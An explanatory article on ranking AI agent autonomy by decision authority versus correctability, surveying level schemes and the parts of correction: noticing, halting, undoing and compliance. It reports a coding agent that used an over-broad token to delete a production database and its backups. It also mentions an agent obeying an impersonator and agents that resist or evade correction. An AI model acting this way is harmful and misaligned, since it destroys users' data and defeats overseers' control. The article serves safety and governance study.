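# Ranking AI agent autonomy by who decides or by whether humans can still stop and correct the agent

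## The question and the two ways of ranking an agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools, over several steps, to pursue a goal someone has set. A tool is any software function the system can call, such as one that edits a file, queries a database, sends a message or moves money. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next question, an agent runs in a loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating.

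People who build, buy or regulate AI agents often grade them by autonomy. Most autonomy scales rank an agent by how much it decides without a person. A rival approach ranks it by whether people can still notice a failure, halt the system, repair the effects and change the system after deployment. The two rankings agree on some agents and put others in the opposite order.

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and choice of tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also reports no consensus, but says that agents usually plan,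 decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, to reach a goal the user defines. None of these descriptions implies that an agent has a mind, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of engineering and deployment, without assuming consciousness.

### What an autonomy level is for

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that autonomy has no standard measure. Several schemes nevertheless sort systems into four to six levels. A familiar model is the driving-automation levels from the engineering body SAE International. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites these levels as a scale that regulation and industry practice can build on.

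Organisations use an agent's autonomy level mainly to choose safeguards. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which limits how high a level it can be given. They then consider the possible impact, whether staff can reverse the agent's actions and who would answer for a mistake. Finally, they pick a level at which they find the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the agent goes back for redesign.

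Autonomy levels also inform people who did not build the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose an autonomy certificate, a document in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. Developers who want to combine agents could read one another's certificates, and evaluators could focus their tests on what matters most at the certified level. For the public, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and records an autonomy level, or a range of levels, for each.

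A level can also help to assign responsibility. Zheng and colleagues say that an organisation should not run an agent at a level that requires more accountability than it is prepared to accept. The person who called the agent corrects its errors directly at their lowest level, while at the highest, where staff only write policies, a failure points to weak governance rather than a badly performed task.

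All of these uses depend on how a scale orders agents. If the agents at the top get the strictest safeguards, changing what the scale ranks by changes which agents get them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 73% of the tool calls on its public API had a person involved in some way, and that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. A safeguard for calls with no person involved would therefore cover about a quarter of calls, while one for irreversible actions would cover less than 1% of actions. Both estimates are rough, because a Claude model classified the calls one at a time and Anthropic could not see any review its customers carried out downstream.

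Product documentation shows a similar mismatch. Staufer and colleagues recorded approval requirements and emergency stops separately from the autonomy level. They found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found no documented stop for four others, all of which run autonomously. Those four may have undocumented stops, but a buyer who knew only an agent's autonomy level could not tell whether it had a documented one.

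### Decision authority, correctability and capability

Decision authority depends on who selects an action and whose approval the agent needs before carrying it out. An agent has high authority when it picks and executes its own actions without waiting for anyone, and low authority when a person picks the actions or the agent must stop at an approval step to wait for a person's consent. This is close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It is even closer to "decision autonomy" in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), the ability of a system to implement decisions without human oversight.

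Correctability is how far people can, after deployment, notice a failure, halt the system, repair its effects and change the system. People may be able to do some of these things but not others. For example, they may notice a failure but have no way to halt the system. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that halting requires a stop button and someone who has both the authority to press it and the evidence that shows when to do so. A correctable agent can still do a good deal of damage, since an action may cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) note in *Can You Undo It?*.

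In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish between approving an action and undoing it. Whether a person must approve an action depends on how developers design the agent's autonomy, while whether anyone can undo it depends on what the tool does and how difficult a rollback would be in practice. In their public-sector examples, a caseworker can amend a pending note before submission, but reversing a completed filing takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. Requiring approval before the filing changes who decides on it but doesn't make it easier to reverse.

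Capability, meaning what a system is able to do, is separate from both. Zheng and colleagues observe that an employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still need a manager's approval, and the same can be true of an agent. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a system may hold broad permissions but perform poorly on long tasks. Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, give some evidence that autonomy in practice does not simply follow capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump with each new model if capability alone had driven the change. Capability can still affect correctability because, as Perez warns, a sufficiently capable system may get around an attempt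 to stop it.

Authority and correctability are both properties of a deployment configuration, meaning the permissions, approval steps, logs, backups and stop controls around a model in use. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents and concluded that what a person can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends critically on the configuration, not only on the model. A single product can contain several configurations. Staufer and colleagues place regular chat at the lowest of five autonomy levels and "deep research", a mode that can be part of the same product, anywhere from the third to the fifth.

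### Four example agents

Four simplified agents, each with a fixed configuration, make the relation between the rankings easier to see.

The repository agent edits program code in a version-controlled copy, where software keeps the earlier states of every file. Nobody approves its edits, but if one breaks the program, a developer restores the previous state. Zheng and colleagues classify this kind of agent as reversible, in contrast to one that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. The agent's work is reversible only while the code stays in the copy, because reverting a local file "does not retract a release" (*When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026). Even inside the copy, restoring an old version of a file can erase a colleague's later work, as Waghmare and Sufi found.

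The payments agent prepares bank transfers, and a person must approve every one. Unlike some real payment systems, this one has no cancellation period, so a transfer is final once the bank executes it. If the approver misses a wrong account number, the money is lost, because approval is the only safeguard. Safin and Balta call a similar configuration a "supertool", an agent with powerful, often irreversible functions that acts only when a human operator triggers each step. They consider it highly viable in regulated work because the human stays in charge of every step.

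The suggestion agent reads earlier correspondence and proposes wording for a reply. It cannot send anything, and the user accepts, rewrites or deletes the proposal. Zheng and colleagues place agents that only advise at the second of their five levels. They add that bad advice can still lead people to make worse decisions, so calling this agent easy to correct assumes that the user reads the proposal before sending it.

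The overnight agent does maintenance while the staff sleep, and it needs no approval. The same credentials give it access to the production system, which customers use, and to the backups. One mistaken command can destroy both the data and the copies engineers would need to restore it, and nobody might check until morning.

An incident similar to the overnight agent example happened at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. According to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent in the editor Cursor was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the system. It used an access token that the company had obtained for managing internet domains, but the token could also be used to delete production data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database and every backup stored at the same level. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type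 »*, reported that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and the Claude Opus model among others, while commentators online blamed Crane. Wicho (2026), in *Cruce de cables*, apparently writing about the same incident, described the data loss as temporary, so an action that is "hard to correct" may still be correctable.

| Agent | Decision authority | Difficulty of correction | Do the rankings agree? |
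|---|---|---|---|
| Repository agent | High | Low | No |
| Payments agent | Low | High | No |
| Suggestion agent | Low | Low | Yes, both place it low |
| Overnight agent | High | High | Yes, both place it high |

Both rankings put the overnight agent at the top and the suggestion agent at the bottom, but they order the repository agent and the payments agent differently. The repository agent ranks higher on decision authority because it acts without asking, which the payments agent never does. The payments agent ranks higher on difficulty of correction because nobody can recall a transfer, while any developer can restore a file. If a company applies its strictest controls to the upper half of the scale, its choice of ranking determines which of these two agents gets them.

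Anthropic's usage data contain similar pairs, though its scores measure risk, which also includes how bad the harm would be. On scales from 1 to 10, calls about moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 1.1 and 8.0. Anthropic could not tell whether the sampled actions were real or simulated.

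### Prediction and purpose

The choice between the rankings raises a question of prediction and a question of purpose, and the answers may differ.

Suppose an observer knows only how much authority an agent has, or only how easily people can correct it. Which fact would help more in predicting the agent's failures depends largely on what the observer wants to forecast. An approval step comes before an action and so affects how often the agent does something wrong, while a backup affects how much of the harm lasts. Writers on agents have emphasized each of the two facts. Safin and Balta cite an argument by Mitchell and colleagues (2025) that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) names reversibility as the most important criterion for how far to automate an action, since it "converts an error into a cost".

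Both rankings make the same prediction for agents like the overnight agent and the suggestion agent, so these agents cannot show which ranking predicts better. Agents like the repository agent and the payments agent can, but such cases may be hard to isolate in practice. Zheng and colleagues expect reversibility to decrease as permitted autonomy increases. Wherever that pattern holds, a list of failures at high autonomy is also largely a list of failures that people could not easily correct, so a researcher has to separate the effects of autonomy and reversibility before attributing the failures to either. Perez examines part of this problem, using about 1,400 incidents to test if a system's autonomy predicts whether anyone stopped it.

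A scale that forecasts failures well can still suit a particular job badly. A company deciding who is responsible for a transfer needs to know who approved it, even if the bank could reverse it within the hour. An engineer planning backups needs to know which effects nobody could undo without them, whoever ordered the actions. Designers of a scale must also decide whether to combine the two properties in one grade. IMDA lists reversibility and level of autonomy as separate risk factors, alongside the scope of the agent's actions. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, combines them. It places a fraud detector that decides automatically at one level if people can override its decisions afterwards and at a higher level if they cannot. A single grade fits more easily on a certificate, but a reader cannot tell from it which property led to it.

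## Scales that rank by who chooses the action

Most published autonomy scales rank systems by who chooses the action, but nearly all of them also include some human ability to stop or correct the system, often in the wording of a single level. For example, one gives a human limited time to veto an action, and another requires a driver who is ready to take the wheel. These additions help explain why the repository agent outranks the payments agent on one scale and can tie with it on another.

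### Ten levels for undersea robots

Engineers usually trace levels of automation to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' manipulators and sensors. Sheridan and Verplank did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for this work, so they wrote a three-page table of ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens shortened this table in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), and most later authors use a list like theirs.

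| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a waiting period | Vetoing it in time |
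| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if someone asks | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Reading any report that comes |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

Up to level 5, a system ranks higher the more of the choosing the computer does. At level 6, unlike at level 5, the action happens if the person does nothing. The veto window at level 6 lets people halt the system, but only until the action begins.

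From level 7 upwards, the computer always chooses and acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator finds out. The operator learns of every action at level 7 but may never hear of any at level 9. The upper part of the best-known authority scale therefore ranks systems largely by whether people can notice a failure, which is one component of correctability. The scale leaves out whether people can repair a failure, so a level 10 system whose every action is easy to undo gets the same rank as one whose actions are final.

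The shortened list also stopped guaranteeing the human enough time to veto. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original table, where the computer at level 6 "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". In the shortened list, the computer at that level allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". A ten-second window would satisfy the shortened wording even if the operator needed a minute to understand the message.

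Sheridan and Verplank's original table broke each level down into functions, such as getting the options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Johnson and colleagues point out that the wording of level 6 implies a function for stopping, but the table has none. Engineers did build stop functions. SUPERMAN, an experimental manipulator system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s, had a STOP button that suspended all action until the operator gave a further signal. The operator could also take over immediately by pulling a control stick.

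### Four stages of a task

A computer may do one part of a task alone and leave another part to a person, which a single number cannot show. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Designers can raise the level of automation at one stage without changing the others. Human-factors researchers later combined the stages and levels into one measure, the degree of automation, which they have used in experiments on how people perform when automation fails.

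The payments agent shows why the stages are useful. Suppose it reads the invoices, compares them with the company's records and selects an account and an amount, and then a person approves the transfer. The first two stages are almost fully automated, but the decision still needs a person's approval. The suggestion agent may automate the first two stages to the same degree, but it cannot carry out any action.

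Automating the early stages can weaken a person's control over the later ones. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a machine that filters the options before a person chooses. They argue that if the person has no other way to learn what the options were, it is unclear that this machine has less power than one that makes the choice itself. Similarly, someone with formal authority to approve a bank transfer may be unable to notice a mistake if the agent supplies both the account number and the summary of the invoice.

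Like the ten levels, the four-stage model ends when the action has been carried out. An analyst can use its acquisition and analysis stages to describe how people might notice a failure, but it has no stage for repairing the effects.

### Driving levels and their adaptations

SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The human driver does everything at Level 0. A Level 1 car has one automated function, and a Level 2 car combines several while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control. At Level 4 the car needs no intervention under its specified conditions, and at Level 5 it needs no driver under any conditions.

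At each level up to Level 3, the car takes over more of the driving. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends instead on who responds when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for, a response J3016 calls the fallback. At Level 3, the system asks a person to intervene. A Level 4 car has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, typically by stopping somewhere reasonably safe. The step to Level 5 only widens the range of conditions the system is designed for.

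The SAE scale includes failure handling, but people do less of it at higher levels. An automatic stop can reduce harm without making the car more correctable, because no person has to notice the problem or order the stop. It may also be more dependable than a driver who has stopped paying attention.

Several authors have adapted the driving levels to AI agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel replace the driver with a "principal", the person or group who directs the system. Their levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as the principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks "without oversight or control". At A.2, the principal must "be ready to take control at any time". At A.3, the system does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for "critical determinations". An A.4 system works independently in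 certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside those circumstances or when it behaves abnormally.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the same levels to machines that work in teams with people. A level 3 agent decides when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that closes a wound alone but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. A level 4 agent has continuous full autonomy "which the human can override", like a warehouse robot that manages stock inside a fenced building, where supervisors can redirect it. The level 5 example, a digital agronomist that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvesting, needs no human oversight.

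The number 4 therefore means something different on each of the three scales. A Level 4 car handles its own fallback, an A.4 agent relies on its principal when something goes wrong, and a supervisor can override Mirsky's level 4 agent. A buyer who knew only that a product was "level 4" could not tell whether a person had any part in handling its failures.

Correctability also affects the bottom of Mirsky's scale. Modern grammar checkers often change a user's text without asking, so a scale based only on authority should rank them well above a tool that only makes suggestions. Mirsky still puts them at level 1, "support", and notes that the user decides whether to accept a correction. The user can reject a change after the tool makes it, much as a developer can with the repository agent's changes.

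### The user's role as the measure

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that autonomy is a design decision, they change only the role and keep the model, tools, environment and request the same. In their example, a user asks for help researching how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

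An operator plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries or completes lines of code. The agent carries out its suggestions only after the operator approves them. A collaborator edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time.

At the level where the user is a consultant, the agent leads both the planning and the work. The user may have no way to take control directly or edit the output, but "may pause the agent at a particular step". The user can also request changes to earlier work and have the agent rerun steps. The pause lets the user correct the agent, although the agent still has to make the correction.

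The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or needs consent for a consequential action. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval. Otherwise, the agent decides for itself, for example by selecting datasets and skipping articles it cannot open.

The observer of a level 5 agent keeps an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues first write that such an agent "comes with no means for" user involvement, but they then give the observer activity logs and a switch that "shuts off all agent activity", which is the only control at that level. They do not say how to design the switch or what monitoring would tell a user when to press it.

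Each step up this scale reduces the user's ability to correct the agent while it works. A consultant can't take over the work as a collaborator can, an approver also loses the regular chance to redirect it, and an observer can only shut everything down. For a research report, these powers cover most of what correction involves, since the agent can rewrite a bad paragraph. They cover less when an agent sends emails or moves money, because rerunning a step does not recall the message or the payment.

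Feng and colleagues also doubt that the approval separating levels 4 and 5 always makes an agent safer. They compare a level 5 agent that earns revenue on its own with a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to do the same. The second agent would seem safer in a safety test based only on whether agents succeed unaided, although the risks are similar. They also worry that users will lose interest and approve actions without examining them.

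### Autonomy, capability and permission

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a more capable model does not automatically get a higher level, and a weak agent can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background without supervision.

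The proposed test, called an "assisted evaluation", does not fully separate autonomy from capability. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches the required score. Otherwise, a user becomes more involved in each round until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. An agent designed to wait for approval would get stuck in the first round, and it could end up with the same level as an agent that failed that round because it lacked skill.

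Zheng and colleagues use two scales instead. Capability runs from C1, a system that returns results when someone calls it, to C5, one that could run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5, and a system's capability sets the upper limit. Feng and colleagues call the calculator agent highly autonomous, but Zheng and colleagues would probably class it as C1, which their table limits to A1.

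An agent's permission level rises as human control shifts from supervising its work to setting rules beforehand. At A1 people do the tasks themselves, and at A2 the agent only gives them advice. The agent begins to act at A3, under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits but don't oversee each step, and at A5 they set policies and the agent makes the operating decisions. Zheng and colleagues summarize the human role at these levels as "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

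The definition of A3 includes correctability. An action at this level must meet at least one of three conditions: it has human approval, it can be reversed to a previous step or, if nobody explicitly approves it, there is some way to mitigate the harm. At A4, actions "may be consequential or irreversible", and A5 agents work without "routine reversibility".

Two systems in use at ExxonMobil show how this affects a decision. One finds and repairs gaps in a platform that collects drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole job from a general goal, which makes it C4, but the company runs it at A3. Reviewers considered its repairs reversible, and staff can check its output against independent data. The reviewers still wanted a person to approve consequential repairs, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data systems or reduce data quality without anyone noticing, and unnoticed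 damage won't be reversed.

The other system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable enough for A3, but the company keeps it at A2, where it only gives advice. Nobody can verify its answers against an independent record or undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

In this scheme, reversibility is a reason to give an agent more authority, but the highest levels no longer require it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an organisation could move a system from A2 to A3 as its rollback tools improve. If an organisation follows their procedure, its A3 agents may be easier to correct than its A2 agents, since reversibility was part of the reason it allowed them to act.

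### Whether anyone should build the top level

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, decides how to call its functions, and decides whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue against building systems at this level.

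Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that risks to people grow as people give up more control. A system that can write and run its own code may do things its developers never anticipated, including getting around their restrictions. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer partly autonomous systems and call for reliable ways to override them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that full autonomy "is not a desirable goal" because the principal loses control. They allow an exception if the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what people intend. They treat a system's power to affect its environment as a separate dimension from autonomy. They also distinguish simulated environments, which people can often reset, from physical ones, where the effects may be irreversible.

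Feng and colleagues also think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest such agents might be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, or for a task so complex that users would introduce errors by intervening. The second case is harder to reconcile with Mitchell and colleagues' position, because there the user's control is a source of failure.

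The main objection to the top level is loss of control, so that objection should be weaker for an agent that people can reliably halt and whose effects they can repair. Mitchell and colleagues' levels do not reflect that difference. Read literally, their top level would include the repository agent if it ran the code it wrote, even inside a copy that developers could restore. The payments agent would rank lower if it only called the bank's existing functions. However, Mitchell and colleagues mainly object to agents that can act beyond limits people have set, so they might not want to prohibit a well-isolated repository agent.

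### Two agents on three scales

Sheridan and Verplank's levels clearly separate the repository agent from the payments agent. The payments agent belongs at level 5 because it executes its suggestion only if a person approves. The repository agent acts without approval, so it belongs at level 7 if the software notifies a developer of every edit, or at level 8 if the developer has to look up the history.

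On Feng and colleagues' scale, the payments agent's level depends on who does the planning. If the agent selects the invoices, prepares the transfers and contacts a person only for consent, the person is an approver and the agent is at level 4. If the person starts and directs each payment, the agent is at level 1, where it also needs approval before acting. The repository agent is at level 5 if developers have only logs and an off-switch, and at level 4 if it asks for help when it gets stuck. If it regularly consults a developer who can pause and redirect it, it is at level 3, below a payments agent at level 4.

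Under Zheng and colleagues' definitions, both agents can be rated A3, the payments agent because a person approves every action and the repository agent because developers can reverse its edits. The repository agent's rating assumes that someone still supervises its work, since an agent that does open-ended work unsupervised belongs at A4. Judging by the oil-field case, a cautious reviewer might instead rate the payments agent A2, where a person would make the transfer.

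| Scale | Repository agent | Payments agent | Higher-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 or 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Repository agent |
| Feng and colleagues | 3, 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 or 4 of 5 | Depends on who plans and who can redirect |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3, or A4 without supervision | A3, or A2 after a cautious review | Tie, or repository agent |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the scales treat approval. Sheridan and Verplank place a system that needs approval in the middle, because a person still decides whether each action happens. Feng and colleagues can place the same system near the top, because an approver no longer plans the work. Zheng and colleagues accept approval as a substitute for reversibility. The payments agent can rank above the repository agent only on Feng and colleagues' scale. That ranking would depend on who plans and directs the work,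 not on the fact that only the payments agent's mistakes are final.

### Objections to a single ladder

Critics questioned such ladders well before today's AI agents. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating definitions of autonomy levels. It proposed a framework covering which people in an organisation a machine supports, how the machine's role changes during a mission and what trade-offs its design involves. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods (2013) rejected the ideas that autonomy is one-dimensional and that levels offer a sound scientific basis for planning its development.

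Johnson and colleagues had made a more detailed case two years earlier. They distinguish two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (operating without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 is fully self-sufficient because it can perform every part of the task, but it may have no self-directedness because it works entirely at a person's direction. So its middle position on the scale describes neither property well.

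They also argue that a level of autonomy has meaning only for a particular task. The vehicles in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless cars, were supposed to complete a course without a driver. Some could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. Such a vehicle is semi-autonomous if the task is the whole course and fully autonomous if the task is an empty road. With a small enough task, almost any machine is fully autonomous. A company could therefore lower or raise an AI agent's level by changing how it describes the agent's task.

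Johnson and colleagues note that the title of the 1978 table containing the original ten levels limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", whereas later researchers applied the levels to whole systems and teams. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. An agent that works for an hour may take hundreds of steps, some with approval and some without, so a single level for the agent has to be an average, a maximum or a description of its usual behaviour.

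Researchers also disagree about whether levels help designers predict human performance. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the data support such predictions. They quote a 1985 warning by Price that earlier methods for dividing work between people and machines required large amounts of performance data that did not exist and probably never would. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach, arguing that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about its use in design. This limited defence suggests that the weaknesses of the ten-level list need not apply to every model with levels.

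The practical argument for a ladder is that people from different professions can use it. Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers, lawyers and risk managers often assess an agent together and may apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. Zheng and colleagues use few levels and define them by observable behaviour and decision authority, so that the definitions do not go out of date with each new model. A multidimensional profile would describe an agent more accurately, but someone would still have to turn it into a decision about what the agent may do.

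Developers can also choose a level before deployment and build the agent to fit it. For example, they can require approval for certain actions without knowing which mistakes the agent will make. They will find it harder to settle in advance how easily people can repair the effects of those mistakes, because that depends on the state of other systems when the agent fails.

A level chosen at design time stays accurate only while the configuration stays the same. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that a developer would have to renew after a change to the agent's tools or environment that could alter how it works with its user. For instance, an agent given a new tool for editing a database might ask for approval more often. If the database's backups stopped working, however, the agent would ask for approval as before, and its level on their scale would not change. Under Zheng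 and colleagues' scheme, the same fault could remove the reason for allowing the agent to operate at A3.

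## What it means for an agent to be correctable

The worry that people may not be able to correct a machine in time long predates AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. He pointed to programs that learned to beat their programmers at checkers within 10 to 20 hours of play. A machine may also finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and then human criticism comes too late. Wiener concluded that if people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

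In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, many other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol.

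Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. If such a decision is wrong, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and the damage is minor and can be undone at little expense. He equated this with choosing systems that are easy to control and with keeping future options open. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that, on this view, many small production units leave more options open than a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure.

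Croy objects that correctability costs money, because someone has to pay for monitoring and the means of correction. Deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be, and Collingridge said people lack that knowledge. Croy recommends only that developers include some easily corrected options among those they pursue. The objection is weaker for an AI agent than for the car of 1908, because developers can often list, before deployment, what the agent's tools could delete, send or spend.

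### Five parts of correctability

According to Collingridge, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can change the technology. Correcting a running agent may also involve stopping it and undoing what it has done, and success depends on whether the agent complies.

A stop button is useless to people who don't know that anything is wrong. Wiener compared their situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand because the body does not sense its own position. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, likewise argue that all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures. Activity logs help only if the people reading them can recognise a mistake. When a language model edits a complex program, even the program's developers often do not understand the effects of a change, so watching the edits in real time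 achieves little, though automated tests may reveal more.

**Halting.** People can halt all or part of an agent's activity. For example, they could revoke the payments agent's access to the bank but let it continue reading invoices. A sudden halt can cause harm. Perez notes that abruptly stopping a chemical plant can release heat and pressure that the running process controlled, so operators must shut it down in a set order. Similarly, a halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and already-sent instructions that someone has to cancel individually.

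**Undoing.** *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's internal state from the state of the world. Operators can always roll back the internal state by cutting text from the agent's context, the information it is working from, but they can only partly roll back what it did to the world. Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring something exactly: there is a full record of its earlier state, the people responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. An email to a customer fails the third requirement even if the sender later deletes it from the customer's inbox. If exact restoration is impossible, people may still be able to compensate for the harm, for instance with a refund.

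Irreversible effects can build up from actions that look minor. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each tool use has a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must pause for human authorisation when the total reaches a limit set by the commander.

Correcting an agent includes changing the system so that it does not repeat a mistake. Restoring a deleted file, for example, does not prevent the agent from deleting it again. People might retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, remove a tool or restrict its permissions. Agents that modify themselves are a particular problem because they could behave well in tests but stop responding properly to later corrections. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) proposes that developers add a section on "Assessed Correctability" to the documentation of such agents.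 The section would report how the agent performs on tests of updating and whether it can edit its own safeguards.

**Compliance.** An agent may resist a correction openly, or acknowledge it and carry on much as before. Sahoo measures compliance as the change in behaviour a correction produced divided by the change the operator intended. A ratio of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a ratio near 0 means it had almost no effect. An agent that complies with everyone is also dangerous. Perez cites one that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

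### Correcting an agent in time

Wiener observed that a driver may see a wall and brake, yet still hit it because human reactions are slow. A simple inequality expresses the same condition for an agent:

*N* + *D* + *H* < *T*

Here *N* is the time people take to notice a failure, *D* is the time they take to decide what to do, and *H* is the time it then takes to halt the agent. *T* is the time from the start of the failure until the harm becomes irreparable.

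Better ways to undo an agent's actions give people more time to stop it. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds. If the deletions had been final, *T* would have been at most nine seconds, and few people could notice, decide and act that fast. If the hosting service kept all deleted data for 30 minutes, an engineer who needed five minutes in total would be in time, even with the same agent and stop control.

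Slow failures can also break the condition if people take too long to notice them. Wiener imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt because of unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, if an agent begins corrupting records and nobody notices for six weeks, a company that keeps backups for 30 days could have no clean copy left to restore.

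Early warnings let people respond before the failure starts, which makes *N* negative. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before the agent committed them. An approval step also gives people time before the action begins. But once the bank executes one of the payments agent's transfers, *T* is zero.

Harm often accumulates gradually instead of becoming irreparable all at once, so it is still worth halting an agent late. If an agent permanently destroys ten files a minute and people need five minutes to notice, decide and halt it, they lose 50 files. Noticing three minutes sooner would save 30 of them.

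### Why the weakest part limits the whole

Strength in one part of correctability often cannot make up for weakness in another, so averaging the parts would hide such weaknesses. For example, a perfect backup does not help if it expires before anyone notices the damage, and a fast stop command does not help if the agent ignores it.

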